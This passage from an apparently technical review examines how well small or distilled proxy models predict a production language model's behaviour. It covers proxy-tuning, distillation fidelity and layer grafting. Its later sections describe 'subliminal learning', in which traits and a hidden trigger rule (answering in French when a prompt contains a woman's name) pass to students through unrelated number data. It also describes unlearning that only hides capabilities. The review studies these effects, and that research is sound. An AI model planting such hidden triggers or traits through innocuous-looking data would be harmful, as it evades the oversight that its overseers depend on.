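| GSM (arithmetic word problems, % correct) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic; lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice, % correct) | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| TruthfulQA (written answers, % informative and true) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |

Post-training evidently has much the same broad effects at all three sizes, such as making the models follow instructions and avoid toxic text, and these effects carry over between models of very different depth. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a small post-trained model as a proxy for a large one. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap, so much of the success reflects how similar the chat models already were on these tests.

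The average also combines widely different test results. Proxy-tuning closed only 53% of the gap on arithmetic, and on written TruthfulQA answers it overshot the 70B chat model by 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues reasonably count the overshoot as an improvement, but it is an error for someone trying to predict the chat model. Even with matching average scores, the proxy-tuned and chat models could answer a particular prompt differently.

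The method was weaker when the extra training taught a specialised skill. Liu and colleagues used a 7B model trained on Python code to steer the 70B model, which then solved 70.7% of the problems in one coding test, compared with 68.9% for the 7B code model alone and 89.2% for the 70B model trained directly on code. On a second coding test, the steered 70B model scored 50.6%, below the 7B code model's 53.6%.

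*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) makes models with different tokenizers compatible by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte of text. It used the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B to steer the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer. The combined model consistently outperformed both Llama alone and the tuned OLMo, so transferring the useful part of the tuning doesn't require a shared family, tokenizer or depth.

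*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) rearranges the formula so that the small model trains with the large model's guidance. During training, it adds the difference between the large model's scores and the untrained small model's scores, weighted by 0.8, to the scores of the small model being trained. Too high a weight can make the small model copy the large one's noise and learn less from the task data. The need for this weight shows that score differences don't transfer perfectly between models, even when the combined system performs well.

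## Distilled students: how closely they match their teacher

Someone who can run a production model often enough can make a proxy by distillation, training a smaller model (the student) to imitate the production model (the teacher). Most developers use distillation to get a model that scores well and takes less compute to run. The user of a proxy wants to predict the teacher's answers and mistakes, but a student can score well without reproducing either.

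### Training on probabilities and training on text

If the teacher's token probabilities are available, the student can learn from all of them at once. Let s(t) be the score that a model gives to token t before the scores become probabilities. At each position in a text, the student minimises

L = −τ² Σ_t p_T(t) log p_S(t), where p(t) = exp(s(t)/τ) / Σ_r exp(s(r)/τ),

and T and S stand for teacher and student. Apart from a constant and the factor τ², this is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The temperature τ flattens both of them. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and under 1% at τ = 1, but 57%, 27% and 16% at τ = 4, so a higher temperature puts more weight on the less likely options. Many developers add a term that rewards the correct answer. This can raise accuracy, but it also pulls the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

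If the teacher returns only text, the student trains on its replies. For a prompt x and a reply y, the loss is

L = −Σ_i log p_S(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}).

Averaged over randomly sampled replies, this loss equals the first one at τ = 1, but each reply shows only one token per position instead of the whole distribution. If the teacher refuses a prompt on 2% of runs, its probabilities for the first token may show this immediately, while someone who sees only text needs 50 replies on average to get one refusal. With closed models, usually only the text is available. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes an experiment that needed next-token probabilities, so it used Qwen3-32B as the teacher instead of Claude, with the 20 most probable tokens at each position.

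A student that trains only on existing text gets no training in continuing from its own mistakes. A draft model has the same weakness when it runs without the production model's corrections. Generalized knowledge distillation therefore adds text that the student writes to the training data and uses the teacher's probabilities to correct it. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares this method with two others.

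Another of the three methods minimises the reversed KL divergence, KL(P_S‖P_T), which barely penalises a student for missing something the teacher does occasionally. If the teacher refuses with a probability of 2% and the student never refuses, the usual KL(P_T‖P_S) is infinite, while the reversed version is only −log 0.98, or about 0.02. The reversed loss still gave the most consistent performance gains in Ramesh and colleagues' tests.

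### Students with the teacher's exact design

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely a student matches its teacher separately from how well it performs. For the match, they used top-1 agreement and average KL divergence on held-out data. Because accurate models agree anyway, they also trained a control student by the same procedure from a different, independently trained teacher. If the control student agrees with the original teacher as often as that teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general ability rather than copying.

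The table gives top-1 agreement on test data. Every student had the same layers and width as its teacher, or as each of the teacher's networks if the teacher was an average of several.

| Task | Network | One teacher network | Five teacher networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-5 | over 99% | not given |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | ResNet-56 | below 80% | 86% at best |
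| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | two-layer LSTM | 86.5% | 90.8% |

Only the LeNet-5 students copied their teachers almost perfectly. On ImageNet, a student with the same design as its teacher gave a different answer for about one image in seven, although their accuracies differed by only half a percentage point.

The 86.5% agreement on film reviews also overstates how closely the student matched its teacher. The single teacher was right on 79.4% of the reviews and its student on 80.4%, so they would have agreed on about 68% if their errors were independent. Correcting for that baseline gives a κ of about 0.58. The control students provide a stricter baseline, and on CIFAR-100 they often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

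A student with the teacher's design could in principle copy it exactly, so lack of capacity cannot be the main reason for the gap. When Stanton and colleagues used a teacher made of 20-layer networks, a 56-layer student matched it slightly better than a 20-layer student did. With a teacher made of 56-layer networks, a 110-layer student was more accurate than a 56-layer one but no closer to the teacher. Having the teacher's depth gave no visible advantage, although the deeper students also had more parameters.

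In one test, the researchers trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100, then distilled students on either that half or the other one. The students distilled on the unseen half were less accurate but matched the teacher slightly better. The best agreement was still only about 85%. This result is a reason to build a proxy using prompts that the teacher did not train on, even if the student scores lower.

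The researchers trace most of the gap to failed optimization, because students often did not match their teachers even on the data they were trained on. With 50,000 extra synthetic images, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only 95% of the training set. With rotated, flipped and recoloured images, agreement fell to about 60%, yet that student matched its teacher better on new images than some students with higher training agreement. More varied data makes the teacher's behaviour easier to determine but the training problem harder to solve.

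Longer training was a poor remedy. For a ResNet-20 student and teacher, going from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement on the training set from 79% to 83%. What worked was to start near the answer. The researchers set the student's initial weights to

θ_S = λ·θ_T + (1 − λ)·θ_random,

where θ_T is the teacher's trained weights. With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a poor solution. At 0.375 it reached nearly 100% agreement on the training set. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights, before any training, had no such effect. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from new random weights.

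The students in these experiments were mostly image classifiers trained from scratch, while a developer who distils a language model usually starts with a student that is already competent. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to distilled language models. But the experiments show that a student can have the same layer structure and width as its teacher, train on the teacher's outputs, and still often disagree with it.

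### Does more data close the gap?

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data would eliminate students' disagreement with their teachers, using up to 20 times as many CIFAR-5m images as the teacher had trained on. As the data grew, agreement on training images and on new images converged, and the difference between them shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images. But both converged to a value below 100%, even for students with exactly the teacher's architecture. The researchers caution that they had not tuned the training settings, which were especially poor for the smaller networks.

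They disagree with Stanton and colleagues on how fidelity relates to performance. With a tenth of CIFAR-100's training images, a student trained on the correct labels reached 35% accuracy, while one trained on the teacher's outputs reached 61%. With all the images, the figures were 74% and 77%. Across different amounts of data, the students that gained more accuracy from distillation also gained more agreement with the teacher. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since accurate models agree more often anyway. Both findings can still hold, because a student with little data has to rely on the teacher, while one with plenty can do well without matching the teacher closely.

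Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared hidden states, by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produced similar hidden states in student and teacher. Distillation brought image classifiers closer to their teachers on this measure, but often left language models less similar to their teacher than ordinary training did. They suggest that distillation may work differently for language. The difference could also come from depth, because the image students had the same layers as their teachers, while the language comparison paired a 24-layer teacher with a 4-layer student of equal width.

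### Language-model students

Ramesh and colleagues distilled Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, common-sense questions and instructions. They measured how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, and how much the wording of their written reasoning overlapped. Distillation raised the 0.5B Qwen model's mathematics score by 10.4%. Small Qwen students gave the same answer as the 14B teacher on up to 89.1% of the problems in AddSub and 94.5% in MultiArith. Both sets contain simple arithmetic, so the students and teacher were probably right on most of the problems.

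In most of the tests, students' performance correlated only weakly with their agreement with the teacher. The exceptions were two sets of arithmetic problems, MultiArith and SVAMP, where the rank correlations were negative, at −0.63 and −0.37. Similarity between the student's and teacher's reasoning was no better an indicator of performance, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.01 on mathematics.

The label "student performance" is misleading, however. The same quantity has a correlation of −0.66 with the student's size, and the text describes that figure as concerning the improvement from distillation. A negative correlation between improvement and agreement may arise because a strong student has little left to gain and already agrees with the teacher on most questions. The study therefore gives good evidence that students can improve without copying their teachers, but weaker evidence that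 the best students disagree with them.

Ramesh and colleagues found support for the first of those points by adding random noise to the teacher's scores before distillation. Moderate noise lowered the mathematics score of a 1.5B student of the 3B model by only 3.6%, and only heavy noise ruined the students' performance. A student can evidently benefit from distillation even without an accurate record of the teacher's preferences to copy.

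The study also includes a student and teacher of the same depth, though Ramesh and colleagues do not describe them that way. The 1.5B student performed best with the 7B model as its teacher, not the 14B model. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, while the 14B model has 48. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the result to the smaller gap in size, but the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of depth. The comparison also measures the student's score, not how closely it matched the teacher.

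Measurements from 2026 confirm that distillation moves language models towards their teachers, but few of them test predictions prompt by prompt. *ResOPD* (2026) tracks the probability the teacher assigns to the student's text. During training on mathematics, the average negative log-probability fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 per token, so the typical probability of a token rose from about 63% to 70%. A student could also achieve this by writing more predictable text, so the result should be compared with the probability the teacher assigns to its own text.

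*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares a student model's tool use with that of its teacher and, as a control, with that of a model that did not teach it. The student, Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on 200 task records from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the control was DeepSeek R1. On one measure of similarity in tool use, the student's score rose from 0.59 to 0.72 towards Claude and fell by 0.05 towards R1. On a second measure, similarity rose by 0.23 towards Claude but also by 0.20 towards R1, so that rise towards Claude is not strong evidence of imitation.

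A student trained on its teacher's complete task records can still work differently from the teacher. According to *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet how to fix software faults and used the same set of actions. But its successful runs shared only 20.4% of Claude's "tool signatures" and its failed runs 19.3%, so success hardly depended on matching the teacher's signatures.

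*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to what a user of proxies needs, because its students learned to predict how much a language model's answers to a trivia question would vary, using an internal representation of the prompt. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variation over 1,000 questions differed a lot between models and was close to zero for Qwen3-4B. The paper suggests that the representation it used did not contain the relevant information.

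Evidence from particle physics is more encouraging. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares 30 pairs of teachers and students that classify sprays of particles. In every pair, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than an identical student trained without a teacher. Distillation also cut the KL divergence between student and teacher by more than half on average. Two students with different designs made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher, so for these classifiers, at least, a shared teacher could largely make up for a difference in architecture.

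### Building a proxy from the teacher's own layers

Since starting close to the teacher's trained weights helped so much, an obvious approach is to keep some of those weights. Yue, Singla and colleagues did this in *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (ICCV 2025). They wanted to train a vision encoder, the component that turns an image into vectors a language model can process, without running the 70B Llama model throughout training. They therefore needed a smaller model that would process those vectors in the same way.

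To choose which layers to keep, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the hidden state after each layer l. This gave an early prediction q_l, which they compared with the final prediction p using KL(q_l‖p). Across 300 text samples, the KL curves suddenly came together at about layer 16 of 28 in Llama 3B, layer 17 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 40 of 80 in the 70B model. The researchers interpret the earlier layers as processing the input and the later ones as determining the next token.

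Their surrogate for Llama 3B keeps the early layers and the last layer unchanged and replaces the eleven in between with a single trainable layer, the "translator", which leaves 18 layers. The researchers trained a vision encoder with this surrogate, then connected it to the full 3B model without further training. They also tried replacing eleven early layers instead, and ran a control in which they trained half of the early layers along with the translator. The table shows accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can identify the objects in a picture, and on SEED-Bench, a broader test of image understanding.

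| Surrogate for Llama 3B | POPE, with surrogate | POPE, with full model | SEED-Bench, with surrogate | SEED-Bench, with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers replaced | 70.4 | 80.1 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| Early layers replaced | 63.2 | 2.7 | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| Late layers replaced, half of early layers retrained | 84.4 | 22.3 | 59.8 | 40.7 |

An encoder trained with the full 3B model scored 81.7 and 54.2, so training with the first surrogate worked nearly as well as training with the real model. In the last row, retraining some of the surrogate's early layers gave the best results with the surrogate, but the encoder then worked badly with the full model. The surrogate still had the same number and type of layers, so its changed weights alone made it a worse stand-in.

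The approach also worked for the 70B model. An encoder trained with a 37B surrogate scored 86.1 on POPE when connected to the full model, compared with 83.4 for one trained with the full model from the start. Unlike a same-depth proxy, this surrogate has the same width as the full model but only about half the depth, so it needs no matrix to translate between hidden states of different widths. On text, its early hidden states are identical to the full model's because the early layers have the same weights.

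The 37B surrogate still answers some questions differently from the 70B model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the surrogate scored 80.8% and the 70B model 82.6%. On HellaSwag the scores were 70.4% and 86.9%, so the two models must have differed on at least 16.5% of the questions. Yue and colleagues did not compare answers prompt by prompt. They name size as the main limitation, since the surrogate is still half as large as the original, which limits the savings.

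### Swapping the teacher's layers back in

If a student's layers correspond to parts of the teacher, it should be possible to swap a layer for the matching part. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports conditions under which this works. In the paper's example, the teacher has five layers and the student starts as a copy of layers 1, 3 and 5. The student's first layer corresponds to the teacher's layers 1 and 2, its second to layers 3 and 4, and its third to layer 5.

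The student trains with three losses. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and another is the KL divergence from the teacher. The third compares the output of each student layer with the output of the block of teacher layers it stands for:

1 − (h_S · h_T) / (‖h_S‖ ‖h_T‖).

This is zero when the two hidden states point in the same direction. After training, replacing any student layer with its corresponding block of teacher layers produces a larger model without further training.

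With Qwen3-4B-Base as the teacher and a 2.7-billion-parameter student, benchmark scores rose smoothly as more of the teacher's blocks were put back into the student. The method also worked for Qwen3-8B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.2 3B. But putting the teacher's layers back gave almost no improvement when a student with the same architecture and the same three losses started from random weights. Putting the teacher's blocks back did work for students that started from copied layers, even if they were trained only on the ordinary next-token loss.

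The correspondence between layers came mainly from the copied weights, not from the layer structure or from training the student to match the teacher. This weakens the assumption that layer 10 of a small model must do the same job as layer 10 of a larger model with the same depth. It does not disprove that assumption, because layers can be swapped only between models of equal width, so the method cannot test a narrower model directly. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy and perplexity, so it is unknown how often the assembled models gave the same answers as the teacher.

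The researchers also trained students of intermediate sizes on the Pile, a public collection of text, and compared them with models of the same size assembled from student and teacher layers. At the larger sizes, the trained Qwen students did worse than the assembled models. The trained Pythia students did better, but Pythia had originally been trained on the Pile. The researchers suspect that training on lower-quality text made the Qwen students forget some of what they had inherited. If so, distillation on such text can make a proxy that starts as a partial copy less like the production model.

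### Where a student is likely to fail

The distillation loss depends only on the prompts in the distillation data, so two students with the same loss can behave differently on all other prompts. The distillation data should therefore resemble the prompts on which the user wants predictions. Adding unusual inputs does not reliably help. Stanton and colleagues tried random noise and pictures of house numbers as extra data for students of a CIFAR-100 teacher, and both made the students agree less with the teacher.

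A student can miss its teacher's rare behaviour even when the prompts come from the right source. If the teacher does something on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If the set contains one example, ignoring it barely raises the student's training loss, because it is only a ten-thousandth of the data. Average agreement will not reveal the failure. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that distillation can alter a model's social biases in ways that standard performance measures do not reflect.

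A behaviour transfers much more easily if the teacher shows it during distillation. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), teachers deliberately trained to have a habit answered prompts chosen to be relevant to it, and students of a different architecture learned from the replies. Some versions of the students showed the habit about as often as their teachers did, but the experimenters selected those versions for this match, so it does not show that a student would acquire the right rate without such selection. Even when the rates match, student and teacher may show the habit on different prompts.

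*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes checks that need only the models' text replies. One measures how often student and teacher agree on whether to refuse borderline requests. Another shows a judge one reply from each model and asks which is the teacher's, then repeats the question with the order swapped in case the judge favours one position. Unlike a benchmark average, these checks would detect a student that performs well but behaves differently from its teacher, though only on the kinds of prompts they include.

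The clearest example of something a student does not inherit comes from unlearning, which means training a model to stop showing a capability, such as dangerous knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that existing methods mostly hide the capability, since a few steps of further training bring it back. When a student with random initial weights learned to imitate such a model, it acquired the desired behaviour but not the hidden capability.

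Distillation makes the removal more durable, which is what Lee and colleagues want, but it creates a serious problem for someone using the student as a proxy. The student may match the production model on every ordinary prompt and still wrongly suggest that a little further training would not bring the capability back in the production model. The opposite error is possible if the student starts from a pretrained model, which may have the capability even if the teacher never did. Lee and colleagues found a related problem in an idealised test, where they trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information. Further training could still bring the capability back, so matching outputs had not made the two models internally alike.

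However, a student may pick up some of its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. *Imprinting* (2026) examines this by distilling harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers on science and mathematics questions alone.

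## Shared initial weights and the traits that distillation passes on

Researchers call this transfer of traits through unrelated data "subliminal learning". Cloud, Le and colleagues first described it in 2025, and their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The effect depends strongly on what the teacher and student have in common, so it can be used to compare the value of shared initial weights, shared data and shared layers.

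Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment in four steps:

1. The experimenter gives the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. The student trains on these requests and replies.
4. The experimenter asks the student questions related to the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

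Experimenters filter the teacher's replies before the student sees them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, kept only lists of positive integers below 1,000. No word about animals could reach the student, but its preference for the teacher's favourite animal still rose.

The effect extends to skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in a phrase, then had it answer unrelated instructions. They trained a copy of the original model on those answers, and its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher model, which wrote the answers, scored 95.2%.

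### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect distillation to pass on a teacher's trait when teacher and student start from the same weights. If those weights are written as one long list, θ₀, and the teacher learns its trait through a small change d, its weights become θ₀ + d. For a given input, the matrix J contains how much each output changes when each weight changes, so the teacher's outputs on that input shift by about J·d.

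The student still has the weights θ₀. If it takes one gradient step with learning rate η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

Δ = η · Jᵀ · J · d.

The dot product of this step with d tells us whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

d · Δ = η · ‖J · d‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the change d has no effect on the outputs the student is trained on. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait by a gradient step on some task, the student's loss on that task also falls, to a first approximation, even though the student was never trained on it.

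The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then mostly reflects differences that existed before the teacher learned the trait, and the student has a different J, so the dot product need not be positive. Models of different widths cannot share all their initial weights, so the argument never applies to a proxy narrower than the production model, even if their layers match.

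Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, study a simple case with handwritten digits. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that the teacher's training ignores. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet afterwards it recognises digits much better than chance. Both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers, so matching one set also changes the other. In these experiments, the effect required the student and teacher to start from the same weights.

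*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the mathematical result guarantees the direction of only the student's first training step, and that the student may recover less of the teacher's change if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. The result also does not prove that transfer is impossible when the student and teacher have different initial weights.

"Shared initialization" has two meanings in this research. For the digit classifier, it means that teacher and student have the same random weights before any training. In most language-model experiments, it means that both are copies of one finished base model, so they also share its training data and data order. The language-model experiments therefore can't establish which of these shared properties matters.

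### Varying one property at a time

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the effects of initial weights and training data. They used versions of the 12-layer Pythia 160M with the same or different initial weights and the same or different data order. They also used 1B models from the OLMo research family that differed in initial weights, training corpus or both.

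Tang and colleagues trained each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal. They then had the teacher continue lists of random three-digit numbers and trained students on 10,000 of the continuations. They trained control students in the same way on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had not learned the preference. Finally, they measured the probability each student gave to the animal after 50 new sentence openings.

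They repeated this with many training settings, usually ten for the teacher and at least 30 for the student. The table gives the share of runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did for the same two models and animal. The other figures cover only those successful runs and show how many percentage points the probability rose above the matching control.

| Teacher and student | Same layers? | Successful runs | Median rise | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Largest rise |
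|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same trained model | yes | 97% | 35.3 | 60.6 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | yes | 47% | 6.0 | 13.6 | 34.9 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | yes | 16% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | yes | 19% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same trained model | yes | 86% | 9.6 | 16.1 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
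| OLMo: same initial weights, different corpus | yes | 37% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same corpus | yes | 48% | 3.4 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | yes | 37% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | no | 18% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | no | 14% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 18.9 |

If the teacher's preference had no effect, the share of successful runs would rarely exceed 2% to 6% by chance, depending on the row. All the shares are well above that, so transfer does not strictly require any of the properties that Tang and colleagues varied.

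However, much less transfers when the student and teacher share only their initial weights than when they start from the same trained model. In Pythia, changing only the order of the training data cuts the median rise from 35.3 points to 6.0. For a preference for dogs, students that shared the teacher's initial weights but not its data order still ended about 7 to 8 points higher, averaged over all runs, than students with different initial weights. Sharing the data order without the initial weights made no significant difference to the average.

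In OLMo, shared initial weights had no detectable benefit. Pairs with the same initial weights and different corpora did no better than pairs that shared neither. Pairs with the same corpus and different initial weights had the highest median of the three mismatched groups, but the differences in average transfer between these groups were not significant.

Tang and colleagues discovered that the published Pythia models meant to differ in initial weights had trained from the same ones, so they retrained two models from new random weights. They also retrained the original with the same initial weights, data order and training software version, but on eight processors instead of 32. Transfer between this rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders, probably because small numerical differences accumulated during training. Someone with a production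 model's complete training recipe might therefore still fail to produce a student that responds to its outputs as an exact copy would.

### No clear advantage from having the same layers

The 160M Pythia models all have the same layers and width, but the pairs with different initial weights had median rises of only 0.8 and 1.9 points. The rise was 2.5 points for Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture, size and training data. That figure covers only dogs, the preference that transferred most strongly between Pythia models, while the Pythia medians cover four animals, so the comparison is unfair to the Pythia pairs. A fairer comparison uses only dogs and keeps a 160M Pythia model as the student.

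| Teacher for a 160M Pythia student | Same layers? | Successful runs | Median rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | yes | 27.6% | 3.3 |
| 410M Pythia, same data order | no | 30.7% | 3.6 |
| 160M Pythia, different initial weights and data order | yes | 14.4% | 5.6 |
| 410M Pythia, different data order | no | 10.9% | 4.0 |
| 1B OLMo, different corpus | no | 11.2% | 4.3 |

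The 24-layer Pythia teachers (410M) did slightly better than the 12-layer ones (160M) when teacher and student shared a data order, and slightly worse when they did not. These small gaps are not strong evidence, because the control score that a student had to beat varied between pairs, but a large benefit from matching layers would be visible. For comparison, when teacher and student were the same trained model, 96% of the dog runs succeeded, with a median rise of 49 points. The 410M model is also wider than the 160M one, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of depth.

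A second experiment used generalized knowledge distillation, in which students trained only on continuations they wrote themselves. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, which included OLMo, Qwen and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The result was lower than with a teacher made from the student's own base model only in pairings that involved Pythia 160M. Pythia 410M and 1.4B, which both have 24 layers, therefore matched the same-base result, but so did pairs of unequal depth, such as Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B. Among the 160M Pythia models, even using the same trained model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

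This kind of transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include the probability of the word "bear". In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the calculation. With Pythia 160M as the teacher and Pythia 410M as the student, almost none remained. So much of what the students learned came directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which two models can share even if their internals are not similar.

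Transfer is also a poor measure of how similar two models are. Similarity is the same in both directions, but Pythia 410M passed more of the preference to 1.4B than 1.4B passed to it. Tang and colleagues ran the number experiment using checkpoints from one model's training as teachers and students for each other. Across 13 sets of these comparisons in Pythia, multiplying one value for the teacher by another for the student accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation in transfer. Weak transfer may therefore mean that the teacher passes on little or that the student picks up little, even if the two models are closely related.

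Most of the detailed evidence comes from very small models without post-training. The medians include only successful runs, so they overstate what a typical run produces. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

### Why other studies found no transfer between different models

Several studies of larger models found that the effect disappears when teacher and student come from different base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on answers from their letter-counting Qwen model. It then scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. The two models differed in developer, training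 and architecture, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In five of the six tests, the student named the animal about as often as before training, or less often. In the sixth, where a Qwen teacher preferred dogs, the rate at which the OLMo student named dogs rose from 11.9% to 13.2%.

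*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) did find a small effect with a lot of data. A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen 2.5 7B teacher with a preference for cats. Afterwards it named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same sequences named them in 57% to 80% of answers. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

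These findings are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues if transfer between different models is real but weak. Even in Tang and colleagues' experiments, 86% of the runs between Pythia and OLMo did not beat every control, so a study that tried only a few settings could easily have found nothing. Tang and colleagues also read the animal's probability directly from the model, which can reveal increases that are hard to detect in a sample of answers.

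Results vary even when teacher and student are the same model. Hadley and Gultepe used a teacher with a system prompt about an animal, and raised a Llama 3.1 8B student's preference for that animal to almost 100%. Hu and colleagues saw very little change in the same model, although they also used number sequences and tried several learning rates. Yet when they searched for the system prompt that best explained the teacher's numbers, they recovered prompts that named the animal, so the information was in the data but the student had not learned it. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt was enough to produce the preference.

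Researchers disagree more fundamentally about why the numbers carry a preference at all. Hadley and Gultepe propose that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it turns a preference for an animal into a slightly different choice of numbers. The link between owls and particular numbers would then be an accident of the teacher's weights, and only a student with the same links could recover the preference for owls from the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that teacher and student must share their initial weights for the preference to transfer.

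To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the preference. This is good evidence that accidental structure matters, though they acknowledge it may not be the only cause. But their teachers and students were always copies of the same trained model, so the experiment does not test whether the original random weights have to match. Tang and colleagues' results contradict the claim that they must, since some transfer persisted despite changes to initial weights, corpus and architecture.

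Hadley and Gultepe also cite earlier findings that shuffling the teacher's numbers destroys the signal, as one would expect from a near-random mapping. But Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, much of the signal came from which numbers the teacher favoured. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. These artificial lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

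Both sets of results would make sense if most of the effect depends on accidental features of one trained model and a small part depends on patterns that different models all learn. Meaningful text seems to carry more of these shared patterns than numbers do. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs of replies from a set of 740,000, choosing those where an instruction to be sycophantic most increased OLMo 2 1B's preference for the better-rated reply. Training on the selected pairs made four unrelated models more sycophantic than training on random pairs did.

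### What a copy of the same base model can pick up

Anyone building a proxy by distillation has reason to start from the production model's own base model, if it is available, because the student may then acquire behaviour that is absent from the distillation data. This would help with the rare behaviours that an ordinary student tends to miss. Such a proxy has the same width and layers as the production model, so it takes as much compute to run. It is easier to use only if the production model is hard to use for other reasons, such as its price or restrictions on access.

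The behaviour does not transfer in full. Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen models, the teachers, to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained copies of the base model, the students, only on the teachers' probabilities for number sequences. The teachers replied in French to 95.5% of prompts with the women's names used in their training. The students did so for 23.5% on average, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. Neither teachers nor students replied in French to prompts with men's names or no names.

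Every French reply from such a student would be a correct sign of the hidden rule, but the student would fail to reply in French to about three-quarters of the prompts that trigger the rule. If a user relied only on whether the student replied in French to separate prompts with women's names from the rest, the AUROC would be about 0.62.

These students learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote needed 50 times as many sequences (4.5 million) and replied in French to at most 17.0% of the prompts that should trigger a French reply.

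## Probes and steering vectors moved between models

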